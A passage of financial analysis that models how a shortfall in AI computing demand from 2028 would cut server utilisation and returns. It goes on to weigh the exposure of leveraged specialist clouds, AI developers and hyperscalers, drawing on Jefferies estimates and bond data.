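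Some critics of AI spending don't expect hardware demand to fall either. In June, Jefferies warned that the main danger was investors realising that hyperscalers and AI developers could not earn a return. *Jefferies: AI Malinvestment Risk Ends Tech Rally* (2026) reports that the bank still favoured memory makers because it expected cheaper tokens to increase use. Demand for memory could therefore hold up even if its buyers lose money.

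### What a shortfall in 2028 would do

The effect on a server depends on two things, how busy it is and how much each hour of work earns. Utilisation follows from planned and actual amounts:

utilisation = planned utilisation × (actual demand ÷ planned demand) ÷ (actual capacity ÷ planned capacity)

Suppose a cloud provider buys $100 of servers at the end of 2027 and plans to keep them 80 per cent busy for six years. The servers bring in $40 a year and cost $9 a year for electricity, space and staff. After annual depreciation of $16.70, the profit is about 36 per cent of revenue. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) implies the same margin for Google Cloud in the third quarter. Google Cloud's margin also includes software and older equipment, so servers rented to AI developers may earn less.

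The table assumes that demand falls short from 2028 until the servers wear out, and that the provider cancels nothing. The return is the yearly rate of profit on the $100, after recovering the purchase price.

| Demand compared with plan | Utilisation | Return at planned rents | Return if rents are 25% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 80% | 21% | 7% |
| 10% lower | 72% | 16% | 2% |
| 20% lower | 64% | 10% | −3% |
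| 30% lower | 56% | 4% | −9% |

Lower rents do more harm than idle time. A 25 per cent fall in rents with full demand hurts more than a 20 per cent shortfall in demand at planned rents. The two would probably happen together, because owners with idle chips cut their prices. Shifting 40 per cent of inference to small models would reduce the computing needed by 11 to 24 per cent if use didn't grow, which roughly matches the two middle rows of the table. The shortfall is measured against the capacity that companies build, so it would begin only after any waiting list had cleared.

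Servers bought at the end of 2026 do slightly better because they earn a year of normal income before the shortfall. With demand 20 per cent lower, they return 13 per cent at planned rents, or 2 per cent if rents are also a quarter lower.

Growing companies have some protection because they can cancel planned capacity. Suppose a provider starts 2028 with 100 units and plans to add 40 during the year, but demand is 20 per cent below plan. If the provider cancels half of the new units, utilisation falls only to 75 per cent and the return to 18 per cent at planned rents. If it cancels all of them, its existing servers are busier than planned. A provider that bought everything two years in advance cannot do this. A temporary shortfall also reduces returns much less than a lasting one. If demand is 20 per cent too low in 2028 but recovers in 2029, the return on the servers bought in 2027 is 19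 per cent.

If the industry's capex is $730 billion in 2026 and $990 billion in 2027, and 65 per cent of it goes on servers, companies will spend about $1.1 trillion on servers over the two years. At $40 of annual revenue per $100 of servers, those servers would have to earn around $450 billion a year. A 20 per cent shortfall in demand would reduce that revenue by $90 billion a year at planned rents, and by $180 billion if rents were also 25 per cent lower. These totals are only a rough guide, because Meta and Google use many of their servers for their own products instead of renting them out.

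### Who would lose most

Specialist clouds that borrow to buy chips have the least room for error. Suppose one borrows $80 of the $100 at 9 per cent and repays it over five years, at $20.60 a year. If demand and rents match the plan, the servers produce $31 a year in cash, which leaves $10.40 after debt payments. If demand is 20 per cent lower, $2.40 is left. If rents also fall by a quarter, the cloud is $5.60 short each year and has to find other money or default. A hyperscaler that paid for the same servers from its own cash would have a poor investment, but no lender could seize the servers.

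The margin can be thin. In the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave had revenue of $1.36 billion and operating income of about $52 million, well short of its $311 million interest bill. Long contracts protect such companies from falling rents as long as their customers pay, but many depend on one or two AI developers. A chip may also outlast its first contract, leaving its last years exposed to lower rents.

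AI developers are exposed differently because they own few of the chips but have promised to pay for many of them. They also lose revenue first when customers move to small models. Payments on a new data centre campus usually start when the capacity is ready, two to three years after the developer signs, so payments on many 2026 deals will start in 2028 or 2029. A developer can use spare computing for research, but that brings in no immediate revenue to cover the payments.

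Some estimates of those bills are too high. *Small Is Beautiful* quotes one that puts AI developers' payments for computing at $852 billion over 2027 and 2028, and concludes that their revenue must more than quadruple in 2027. Anthropic's filing lists only $70.7 billion due within twelve months. Even if Anthropic paid an average of twice that in each of the two years, the total would reach $852 billion only if OpenAI paid most of its $730 billion of contracts in the same period, and many of those contracts run for much longer. The developers' commitments are very large compared with their revenue, but they don't all fall due in 2027.

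The hyperscalers can survive a bad investment, since advertising, retail and ordinary software bring in cash that small models don't threaten. Their risk comes partly from relying on AI developers for revenue. 龙 reports in *Jefferies警告“2008时刻* that Jefferies estimates OpenAI and Anthropic provided 45 per cent of Google's cloud revenue and 25 per cent of Azure's in the second quarter. The bank expected their share of AWS's revenue to reach 12 to 18 per cent in the third quarter. Chris Wood, the bank's head of equity strategy, likens the cloud providers' contracts to unsecured loans to two companies that lose money. He expects "large-scale capital destruction" in the US as customers move to cheap Chinese models, and thinks lenders will end the boom.

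Lenders have become only slightly more cautious. The five largest borrowers, which include Oracle, had sold $229 billion of bonds in 2026 by the time of Wood's report, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Since early June, the extra interest that investors demand to hold Amazon, Google and Meta bonds instead of government bonds has risen by 0.13 to 0.16 percentage points. According to Privorotsky, 78 of the 91 hyperscaler bonds issued in 2026 were trading below their issue price by the end of August, but bond prices also fall when interest rates rise generally.

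Alphabet is also exposed because it has guaranteed $98.5 billion of what other companies owe for data centres and power equipment. If a tenant fails to pay, Alphabet may have to pay instead, probably when its own cloud has spare capacity. Microsoft has also committed to leasing buildings. Meta is less exposed to customers leaving because it sells little computing to outsiders. If small models become good enough to run Muse, they would lower Meta's costs directly, and its loss would come from having bought more servers than its own products can use.
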